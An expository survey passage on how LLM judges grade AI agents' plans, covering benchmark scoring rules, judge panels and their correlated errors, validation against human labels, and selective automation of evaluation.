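If a failed plan scores zero, we can't tell a bad plan from one with a syntax error, such as a missing bracket. Averaging scores over only the plans that pass the gate is worse, because it ignores the plans that fail. Suppose planner X gets 40% of its plans through the gate and the judge accepts 90% of those, while planner Y gets 95% through and the judge accepts 80%. X has the higher acceptance rate among plans that pass, but it produces an acceptable plan for only 36% of tasks, compared with 76% for Y. X's passing plans may also come from easier tasks.

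### One judge per criterion

In a weighted sum of separate grades, small strengths can make up for a fatal flaw. With the contact-centre weights, a plan that wouldn't answer the question at all could still score 85 out of 100, more than the 79.5 given to the sensible first draft of the refund plan.

Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AdaPlanBench*, avoid this by setting a minimum for every criterion. Their benchmark, from June 2026, has 307 household tasks. A judge checks each plan against a hidden list of missing tools and user preferences, and the planner learns about a restriction only after breaking it. Three more judges score the plan from 1 to 5 on eight dimensions:

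- feasibility with ordinary household items
- physical plausibility
- order of steps
- effectiveness
- concreteness
- safety
- awareness of consequences
- autonomy, meaning that the plan needs no outside help

The planner succeeds if its final plan breaks no restriction and the judges' average score is at least 4 on every dimension. The judges don't compare the plan with a gold plan, so an unusual solution can pass.

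One task was to repair a table lamp with damaged wiring. GPT-5's plan was to unplug the lamp, label it as dangerous and store it in a box. That is safe but leaves the lamp broken, and the judges gave the plan 1.33 for effectiveness. The plan fails under the minimum rule, but it would have averaged 4.5 if it had scored 5 on the other seven dimensions.

The minimum rule also discards information, because a plan that barely misses on one dimension gets the same failing grade as a very poor one. The choice of threshold can reverse the ranking of two models. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on more tasks than GPT-5 Nano with a threshold of 3 (69% to 54%), but on fewer with the benchmark's threshold of 4 (35% to 42%). Liu and colleagues describe the order of the models as largely unchanged across thresholds, which is fair for most pairs but not for this one.

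The success rate also combines two weaknesses that a developer would need to fix differently, breaking restrictions and falling short on the eight dimensions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's final plan broke no restriction on 91% of tasks, the highest share of the ten models, so nearly all its failures came from the eight dimensions. GPT-5 Nano's final plan broke none on only 68% of tasks, and more than half of its failures came from broken restrictions.

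### A reference-free and a reference-based judge side by side

An early example of this design is in *Venn Diagram Prompting* (Mahendru and Pandit, June 2024), which tested a new way of prompting GPT-4 to answer questions from long documents. One judge read the question, the documents and the answer, and scored the answer out of 10. Another read only the answer and a reference answer, and scored their similarity out of 5.

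Both judges preferred the new prompt on three sets of questions. They disagreed on the fourth, about companies' financial reports:

| Prompt | Reference-free judge | Reference-based judge | Average, as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 8.47 of 10 | 3.47 of 5 | 77.1% |
| Standard | 8.10 of 10 | 3.70 of 5 | 77.5% |

Mahendru and Pandit have a good explanation for the reversal, which is that the people who built that set wrote the reference answers with the standard prompt, so answers from the same prompt resembled them. The scores seem to come from only about 20 questions, so the reversal could also be chance. Either way, the average is a tie, and someone who saw only the average would have no reason to look for an explanation.

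The same thing happens with the two plans for the broken blender. Averaging F1 with the reference-free score puts plan B, which risks paying the customer twice, slightly ahead of plan A, the valid alternative (73% to 72%). The separate scores at least show that plan A is unusual but looks sound, which is a reason for a person to read it.

Few plan-grading systems seem to pair a reference-free judge of structure with a separate reference-based judge of content. The closest match is the one-shot evaluator of Nathan and colleagues, which uses a single prompt both to check format and dependencies from the plan alone and to match the steps with the gold plan. A plan can fall into the lowest tier, "Extremely Bad", either because it missed most of the gold steps or because it lacked a closing bracket, and the tier alone doesn't show which.

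### Using the gold plan for structure instead

The roles can also be reversed, with the gold plan used to check structure and a judge to assess content. *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (Shemla, Yakobe and colleagues, May 2026) appears at first to do this. Shemla, Yakobe and colleagues trained two small models to plan industrial maintenance tasks without a tool list in the prompt.

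The structural score, AT-F1, is the F1 between the set of tools that the planner's plan calls, along with the server that provides each tool, and the same set for the gold plan. For example, one question is which failures of a chiller its sensors can detect. The gold plan looks up the chiller, lists its sensors, lists its possible failures, and then matches failures to sensors. A plan that skips the lookup has a precision of 3/3, a recall of 3/4 and an F1 of 86%. AT-F1 ignores the order of the calls.

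For content, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored plans from 1 to 5 on six dimensions, including efficiency and dependencies, and the team averaged the six scores. The paper's appendix shows that this judge also saw the gold plan and that a 5 meant matching it. The team presents the judge as a counterweight to AT-F1 because it can accept valid alternatives, but both scores are reference-based, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the judge had worked without the gold plan. The trained models had also learned from gold plans for similar tasks, which would help them on both scores.

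| Planner | AT-F1 | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, untrained, no tool list | 0 | 1.88 |
| Gemma, untrained, with tool list | 0.47 | 2.88 |
| Gemma, trained | 0.635 | 3.60 |
| Qwen3, trained | 0.605 | 3.78 |
| Gemma, trained, 8-bit (separate comparison) | 0.617 | 3.78 |
| Gemma, trained, 4-bit (separate comparison) | 0.642 | 3.74 |

The scores agree on large differences, such as the benefit of training, but not on small ones. Gemma scores higher than Qwen3 on AT-F1 but lower with the judge. The 4-bit version of Gemma, which stores the model's numbers less precisely, also scores higher than the 8-bit version on AT-F1 but lower with the judge.

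I wouldn't read much into either reversal. The test has only 30 tasks, and another run of the trained Gemma model with the same settings got 3.88 from the judge instead of 3.60. That gap is larger than the one between Gemma and Qwen3.

### Votes and arbiters

*Reference-Guided Verdict* (Badshah and Sajjad, August 2024) is an early example of the voting design. It also concerns question answering, not plans. Three models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-3.5) each read a question, a reference answer and a new answer, and decided whether the new answer was correct. The majority verdict was the final grade, and in most cases it agreed with the human majority better than a single judge did.

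A majority verdict doesn't show whether the vote was 3–0 or 2–1. On the hardest of the three question sets, the judges were unanimous on only 72% to 75% of answers, so about a quarter of the verdicts depended on one vote. The judges were the same three models that had written the answers, so a model sometimes cast the deciding vote on its own answer.

*DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025), a follow-up from March 2025, calls a third judge only when the first two disagree. The third judge gives its own verdict, and the majority wins. This happened for 1,318 of 7,500 answers, or 18%. Having the same three models vote on every answer would have produced the same verdicts, and therefore the same accuracy, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree. However, the design doesn't show when the third judge would have objected to a verdict the first two shared.

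Voting helped in this study. On Llama 3.1 70B's answers to four sets of 300 questions, the reported κ values imply that the combined verdict differed from the human majority about 40 times, compared with about 75 for the best of the three judges. One likely reason is that all the judges had the reference answer, so many of their mistakes were slips, such as ignoring it. Different models are less likely to make the same slip than to lack the same knowledge.

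When judging plans, an arbiter who is called only when two judges disagree can't catch the errors both judges miss, which is where an arbiter is most needed. If both fail to notice that plan B never checks for a chargeback, they agree that it is fine, and nobody calls the arbiter. A developer could also have a person review a random sample of agreed verdicts to estimate how often this happens.

### How closely do three averaged judges agree?

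To grade household plans, Liu and colleagues averaged the scores from three judges, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.6-Flash. They report that the standard deviation across the three judges was below 0.30 points on every dimension.

The spread of 0.30 between judges is calculated from each judge's average score for a planner, not from scores for individual plans. Suppose one judge gives two plans 5 and 3 and another gives them 3 and 5. Both judges average 4, so the spread is zero, although they disagree about which plan is better. A spread of 0.30 also isn't tiny here, since the average feasibility scores of all ten planners lie within 0.24 points of one another.

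The team also compared the judges' averages with human scores for 240 final plans. More than 80% of the human scores were within one point. At least 60% matched exactly on six of the eight dimensions, all but physical plausibility and effectiveness. A close match on autonomy is almost automatic, because plans averaged 4.98 out of 5 there. The two exceptions matter more, because effectiveness had the lowest average, 3.7. A plan needs a 4 to pass, so a difference of one point can decide the result. Only one person scored each plan, so we don't know whether two people would have agreed any better.

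The check for broken restrictions uses a single judge, GPT-5.4, rather than a panel. GPT-5.4 found exactly the same violations as the human majority in 149 of 166 cases.

Averages can also be misleading if different judges grade different planners, because one judge may be stricter than another. Oota and colleagues kept their two judges' scores separate for this reason.

### Why extra judges add so little

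Averaging works well when judges make unrelated mistakes. Suppose each of n judges has errors with variance σ² (roughly, the average squared error), and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ. The errors are unrelated when ρ = 0 and rise and fall together when ρ = 1.

The variance of a sum includes each judge's own variance, nσ² in total, plus ρσ² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different judges. To get the variance of the average, we divide by n²:

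variance of the average = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

More judges shrink only the second term. The first term, ρσ², stays the same however many judges there are. This is the variance for σ² = 1:

| Judges | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The typical error is the square root of the variance. At ρ = 0.4, if a single judge is typically off by 1 point, a panel of three is typically off by 0.77, a panel of nine by 0.68, and any larger panel by at least 0.63.

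A panel of n judges with an average correlation of ρ does as well as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this in May 2026 with nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and 100 people had labelled each pair. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent ones.

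The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of pairs, and its best member was right on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

Part of the correlation may come from the material, since Kohli deliberately included pairs on which people disagree. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (September 2026) found a similar problem with a different task, choosing the better of two responses. The correlation among ten openly available models was 0.206, which makes them equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't remove the shared errors.

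Neither study graded plans, so the correlation for plan judges could be higher or lower. The six-judge jury in AgentJudgeBench did no better than the best single judge, which suggests that the correlation isn't low.

The formula is also optimistic because it covers only errors that vary from plan to plan. If every judge grades one point too high, the average will be one point too high, however many judges there are. *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (2026), a benchmark of planning in physical settings, had three families of judges score the same answers. The same planner came first each time, which suggests that the choice of judge did not determine the winner. But the judges shared the same references and rubrics, and the paper warns that these can bias all of them in the same direction.

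*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) gives an example of a shared blind spot. Seven judges detected edits that made a claim cover more cases, but largely missed edits that made it more certain. A vote among the seven would probably miss them too. The paper recommends testing a judge with two kinds of edit, one that should not change the verdict and one that should, and reporting both results. For a plan, the first edit could swap two independent steps, and the second could delete a necessary one.

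A second judge with the same prompt and information as the first will probably repeat many of its mistakes, even if it is a different model. A program that checks dependencies, or a judge that has documentation for the claims tool, is more likely to catch problems the first one missed.

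## How is a plan judge checked against human labels?

Judges that agree with one another may all miss the same errors, so a developer also has to compare a judge's grades with human labels. The result depends heavily on what the labelers saw and how often they agreed with each other. In a study from June 2026, one judge matched human labels in 92% of cases when it had reference answers. In another study, from October, trained military planners often disagreed with each other, which makes any judge's agreement with them hard to interpret.

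### A validation study, step by step

Suppose an online shop wants to validate a judge for its refund plans, about 5% of which are bad. A random sample of 200 plans would contain about ten bad ones. If the judge caught seven of the ten, its true detection rate could be from about 40% to 89%. The shop therefore needs extra plans that are likely to be bad, for example from weaker planners or harder requests. Some should come from the plans the judge accepted, because those include any bad plans it missed.

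*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, used this kind of sample to check its judge. One annotator labelled 320 responses spread across different models, tasks and subjects. Overall agreement on such a sample doesn't estimate agreement in everyday use, as *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) points out about its own sample of meeting summaries. To estimate that, the shop should measure the judge's error rates on good and bad plans separately, then weight them by how often each kind of plan occurs in everyday use.

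Next, at least two people label the plans without seeing the judge's verdicts or each other's labels. In the study of user disagreement, a second annotator labelled 100 of the 320 responses this way. The annotators of the meeting summaries also had to give a one-line reason for every label, which should make disagreements easier to settle.

Agreement between annotators indicates how clear the task is, but a judge that agrees with human labels about as well as people agree with each other may not make the same distinctions they do. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, two annotators chose among four answers to a question about what became of a model's original claim. Their κ with each other was 0.54, and the judge's κ with the human labels was 0.52. Where both annotators gave the same answer, however, the judge matched it only 44.9% of the time. This rose to 85.2% when the study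 merged the four answers into two.

The shop can then compare the judge with the majority label, or have a third person settle disagreements, as the JudgeEval team did. For an agreement rate p on n independent plans, an approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 90% agreement, the margin is about 6 points with 100 plans and 3 points with 400.

Finally, the shop stops changing the judge's model and prompt and tests the judge on new plans, including some from new planners and harder tasks. If it reports agreement with human labels on the plans it used for tuning, as the contact-centre team may have done, the figure will probably be too high.

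### The 720 labels in Agent Planning Benchmark

Sun and colleagues compared several judges with human labels for their benchmark, which has 4,209 cases in 22 fields. In some cases, the planner has to write a complete plan. In others, it is given the start of a trajectory and has to supply the next one to three actions. The rest test how it handles distracting tools, broken tools and impossible requests.

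Besides labelling each answer correct or incorrect, the judge gives it a severity grade from 0 (failed) to 1 (no errors) in steps of 0.2. A complete plan gets 0.8 if it has only a minor fault, 0.6 if it gets one key part wrong, and 0.4 if some steps are right but the sequence doesn't work. The judge also marks any of six error types:

- E1: the planner misunderstood the goal.
- E2: the plan leaves out part of the task, or the agent stops too early.
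- E3: the plan breaks an explicit constraint.
- E4: the logic fails, for example because a step needs a result that no earlier step produces.
- E5: the plan misuses a tool.
- E6: the plan relies on an invented tool or fact.

In one case, a user wanted to buy the toy cars in a picture for three nephews, plus any extra cars needed to give each boy the same number. GPT-5's plan calculated how many extra cars to buy but priced only the ones in the picture. This E4 error is easy to miss because every step looks reasonable.

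The team compared five judge models with human labels on 720 cases. All five graded the cases with reference answers, and Gemini 3 Pro also graded them without reference answers. The counts below are calculated from the reported agreement, precision and recall, which imply that people labelled 413 answers correct and 307 incorrect.

| Judge | Saw references? | Agreement with people | Incorrect answers passed | Correct answers rejected |
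|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 92.22% | 44 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Yes | 89.58% | 42 | 33 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 88.61% | 28 | 54 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 80.83% | 96 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 78.61% | 114 | 40 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Yes | 75.14% | 88 | 91 |

Gemini's agreement with human labels was 92.2% ± 2.0 points with references and 80.8% ± 2.9 points without them. The 11.4-point difference is too large to be chance, since its interval would run from about 8 to 15 points even if the two versions of the judge had never made a mistake on the same case. References raised κ from about 0.60 to about 0.84.

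The reference also reduced both kinds of mistake. Gemini rejected 12 correct answers with the reference and 42 without it, which suggests that its main effect was not to make Gemini reject unusual but valid answers.

The choice of model mattered about as much as whether it had a reference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with references did no better than Gemini without them. GPT-5 passed the fewest incorrect answers, so a developer who mainly wants to catch bad plans might prefer it to Gemini, even though it agreed less often with the human labels overall.

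If these error rates carried over to a planner that produces good plans 95% of the time, only about 26% of the plans that Gemini flagged without a reference would be bad. With a reference, about 61% would be.

The judge's agreement with human labels is less certain to carry over to complete plans. In the human-labelled sample, Gemini passed 55% of GPT-4o's answers. In the full benchmark, it passed 58% of GPT-4o's next-step predictions but only 20% of its complete plans. For all 12 planners, the pass rate in the sample is closer to the rate for next steps than to the rate for complete plans. The sample's 720 cases therefore probably include few complete plans, or unusually easy ones, and agreement on typical complete plans could be lower.

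### Did the annotators see the references?

The annotators almost certainly saw the references, because they recorded whether a correct answer differed from the reference. This favours the judge that saw the same references. If a reference omits a necessary check, the annotators and the judge may both accept a plan that omits it, and their shared mistake will count as agreement. The annotators in AgentJudgeBench's human study also saw the score they were checking.

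Sun and colleagues did all the annotation themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had generated many of the reference trajectories, and three of the authors checked the material for complete plans, with two reviewers for each task. These checks should have removed many errors, but the people who labelled the answers belonged to the team that had already approved the references. The team doesn't report how often two annotators agreed on the 720 labels, so we don't know how much of the remaining 8% disagreement comes from the judge's errors.

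A simple remedy would be for annotators to label each plan before seeing the reference, then read the reference and record any changes. A developer could then compare the judge, with and without the reference, against both sets of labels. If the gain from the reference nearly vanished on the first set, most of it would come from the judge and annotators having seen the same reference. If the gain only shrank, the result would be harder to interpret, because the reference may also have corrected some of the annotators' mistakes.

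The separate test on valid alternatives covers 267 correct answers, 54 of which differed from the reference. When given references, Gemini accepted 98.1% of the answers that followed them and 92.6% of the alternatives. This may reflect a slight bias against alternatives, but Gemini rejected only four answers in each group. GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern, accepting 90.1% of the answers that followed the references and 96.3% of the alternatives. The team doesn't report how Gemini did on the 54 alternatives without references, which would have shown more directly whether the references made it more likely to reject them.

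The test for self-preference is also reassuring but small. Gemini passed 81.7% of its own answers, and people passed 78.3% of them. Across the 12 planners, Gemini was about four points more lenient than people on average, so it wasn't unusually lenient with its own answers. But the percentages are consistent with 60 answers per planner, which would make the 3.3-point difference only two answers. With so few answers, the test could easily have missed a moderate bias.

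### When experts disagree

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) covers mission analysis, a task with less clear-cut answers. In this stage of military planning, a staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a solution. A model reads ten to twelve documents about an invented crisis and writes a brief. The judge, GPT-5.6, grades the brief against a rubric of pass/fail items. It doesn't see the documents, but every item includes the correct answer.

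Four planners with military planning credentials graded ten briefs on 19 items each, using the same information as the judge. Their κ was 0.42, and it ranged from 0.30 to 0.60 between pairs of planners. They split two against two on 26 of the 190 verdicts. The team dropped those and compared several candidate judges with the majority on the other 164:

| Judge | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, strict prompt | 78.0% | 0.54 |
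| GPT-5.6, softer prompt | 73.2% | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.6% | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.6% | 0.34 |

The strict version of GPT-5.6 has a higher κ than the experts, but the comparison favors it because a majority of four planners is less erratic than one planner and dropping the ties removed the most disputed items. A fairer test holds out one planner at a time and compares both the judge and that planner with the majority of the other three. In that test, the judge's average κ was 0.46 and the held-out planner's was 0.52, so the judge is close to an average expert and perhaps slightly worse.

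The sample is too small to measure small differences reliably. The judge's 78% agreement has a margin of error of about 6 points, and its lead over Gemini comes from nine verdicts. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used the same verdicts to choose the model and prompt, so the κ of 0.54 is probably a little high.

The paper describes the judge as grading like a fifth planner because adding it to the panel barely changed the panel's κ (from 0.42 to 0.41). That is a weak test when the planners agree so little with each other. Their average pairwise κ was 0.43, so adding a judge that averaged only 0.30 with them would still have left the panel's κ at about 0.38.

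*AltRA-Test* (2026) is a formal test that also compares a human panel with a mixed one. The paper warns against using it when human agreement is very low. On a dataset with known answers, where people were 94% accurate, the test passed eight of the nine judge setups that were at least as accurate as the average person and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

The MA-Bench judge was least reliable on critical mistakes. Some rubric items describe a mistake, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact, and a "pass" means that the brief made it. On the 22 items about critical mistakes, the judge found the mistake ten times and the expert majority only twice (κ = 0.21). The team blames the confusing wording of these items, and later corrected 13 that were worded the other way round.

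In this study, rankings of models are more dependable than individual verdicts. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked 16 models in nearly the same order (ρ = 0.94), but both used the same rubric, as did the experts. The study shows that the judge applies the rubric roughly as planners do. It does not show whether a high-scoring brief is a good mission analysis, which the team says would require experts to rate whole briefs against the documents.

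### What expert disagreement does to measured accuracy

When experts disagree, at least some of their labels must be wrong, if there is a right answer at all. Even a perfect judge will then appear to make mistakes. Suppose each expert is right with probability a, their mistakes are independent, and half the correct verdicts are passes. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability a² + (1 − a)². Chance agreement is 50%, so

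κ = (2a − 1)²

A κ of 0.42 gives an a of about 82%. The majority of three such experts would be right about 92% of the time. This is how accurate a judge would appear to be if its own mistakes were also independent:

| Judge's true accuracy | Measured against one expert | Measured against a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 82% | 92% |
| 90% | 76% | 83% |
| 80% | 69% | 75% |

These figures are rough, because real experts share some of their mistakes and some items may have no right answer. Still, they show that a judge can agree with experts more than the experts agree with each other, although both *MA-Bench* and *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* call agreement between people a ceiling. In this example, a perfect judge would have a κ of 0.65 with each expert, compared with 0.42 between experts.

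Measuring a judge only on items where all the human labellers agree can overstate its accuracy, because those items are usually easier. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled every reply, and the judge did better on replies where more of them agreed. All five agreed on only about a quarter of the replies.

Mistakes in the human labels make a good judge look worse than it is when they are independent of the judge's own mistakes, but they can make it look better when the judge makes the same ones. Agent Planning Benchmark is more exposed to shared mistakes. Independent mistakes are easier to see in MA-Bench, though shared ones are possible there too because the experts and the judge used the same rubric answers.

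### Does a better grade lead to a better result?

A judge can agree with people about which plans are good even if those plans don't work. Some evidence on this comes from an experiment in which Sun and colleagues had planners revise their plans after a critique from Gemini 3 Pro. The table compares grades and results before and after revision, on 200 tasks from ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for using tools, and 200 from tau2-bench. ToolSandbox scores an agent's trajectory out of 100, and tau2-bench gives an average reward between 0 and 1.

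| Benchmark | Planner | Plans judged correct | Result when executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox | GPT-4o | 61.5% → 84.5% | 79.2 → 83.3 |
| ToolSandbox | Qwen3-VL-235B | 75.5% → 88.0% | 79.1 → 84.6 |
| ToolSandbox | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.5% → 92.0% | 86.0 → 89.4 |
| tau2-bench | GPT-4o | 35.0% → 65.5% | 0.56 → 0.63 |
| tau2-bench | Qwen3-VL-235B | 32.5% → 62.5% | 0.58 → 0.61 |
| tau2-bench | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.0% → 83.5% | 0.62 → 0.69 |

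On tau2-bench, the share of plans judged correct rose by 30 to 40 points, but the average reward rose by at most 0.07. The smallest reward gain, 0.03, is equivalent to solving six more tasks out of 200 and could easily be due to chance.

Part of the gap is expected because the result also depends on the agent. But the same judge wrote the critiques and graded the revisions, so planners may have fixed the faults this judge detects and missed others.

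In a separate experiment that raises the same concern, six open models revised their own complete plans. With general instructions, the share of plans judged correct changed by −5 to +7 points. With a list of the judge's six error types, it rose by 13 to 29 points. The list may have helped the models find real faults, or it may have shown them what the judge looks for.

The critic also had information that a reference-free judge wouldn't have. Its input included a valid sequence of actions and the success criteria for tau2-bench, and the milestones for ToolSandbox. Sun and colleagues told it not to reveal any of this, but pointing out a missing prerequisite can still give a strong hint. They didn't compare it with a critic that lacked this information, so the experiment doesn't show that reference-free critiques would have helped.

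It also doesn't show whether the judge can predict which plans will succeed. To show that, we would need to compare each plan's grade with its own result, as Oota and colleagues did for ALFWorld.

### How much grading can a judge take over?

A developer can't tell from a single agreement rate which verdicts need a second look. An alternative is to let the judge decide the clearest cases and send the rest to a person. In *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (September 2026) worked out how many cases a judge can decide while keeping its error rate below a chosen limit. Their study covers finished trajectories rather than plans.

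The judge scores how likely each trajectory is to have succeeded, and software rejects every trajectory at or below a cut-off score. The error rate is the share of rejected trajectories that had succeeded. The developer sets a maximum error rate, such as 10%, and an acceptable chance of exceeding it, such as 5%. The developer then uses labelled examples to find the cut-offs that meet both conditions, and chooses the one that rejects the most trajectories. Software can also accept trajectories using a similar cut-off at the top of the scale.

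*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) offers a similar guarantee for a judge of answers, which searches the web when it is uncertain and passes the case to a person if it is still uncertain. The guarantee assumes that the labelled examples are independent, which they aren't when many agents attempt the same tasks, because most agents tend to fail the hard ones. The formula for correlated judges applies here, with attempts at a task in place of judges. One of the web datasets has 512 attempts at 32 tasks, or 16 per task, and the correlation between outcomes on the same task is 0.80. The effective sample size is 512 / (1 + 15 × 0.80), or about 39 independent attempts.

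With the error rate limited to 20%, a method that ignored this allowed 98% of these attempts to be rejected automatically. Gan and colleagues repeatedly drew new sets of 32 tasks from the same data. The error rate exceeded 20% in 17.5% of the draws, although the method was supposed to keep that share to at most 5%.

This example also shows that an error limit can be too loose. Only 16% of the attempts had succeeded, so rejecting all of them unread would have given an error rate of 16%, which is within the limit. Rejecting 98% would discard most of the successes and leave about ten attempts for a person to read.

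To account for repeated tasks, the team resamples whole tasks instead of single attempts:

1. Draw as many tasks as the dataset has, with replacement, and keep all the attempts at each.
2. Compute the error rate at each of 40 possible cut-offs.
3. Repeat this many times.
4. Keep a cut-off only if its error rate stays within the limit in nearly every draw. The test is stricter than 5% because there are 40 chances to be wrong.

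In simulations with as few as 20 tasks, the new method failed to meet its guarantee in at most 1% of trials. The simpler method also worked in the simulations and failed on only one real dataset, so there is only limited evidence that it is dangerous. But the new method automated about as much work in most cases, so there is little reason to risk using the simpler one.

With a maximum error rate of 10%, a small judge trained for the purpose could replace human checking for 30% of the trajectories in a tool-use dataset and 59% of those in a web dataset labelled by experts. GPT-5.6 Sol could replace it for 70% of the web trajectories but none of the tool-use ones. A judge that does well on one kind of task may therefore need a person to check everything on another. Rescaling the judge's scores wouldn't help, because the method uses only their order.

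The same correction applies to studies of plan judges. If the 12 planners in Agent Planning Benchmark's human-labelled sample had answered the same 60 tasks, and the judge's mistakes on plans for the same task had a correlation of 0.3, the margin of error on its 92.2% agreement with the human labels would be about 4 percentage points instead of 2. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) also cautions that a guarantee of agreement with human labels doesn't certify that the verdicts are correct.

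Nearly all the automated decisions in the study by Gan and colleagues were rejections. With a maximum error rate of 10%, no judge could safely accept trajectories on any dataset. This seriously limits the use of judges for grading good planners. If 95% of plans are good, even a perfect judge that can only reject plans could handle at most about one in 18, and people would have to read the rest.
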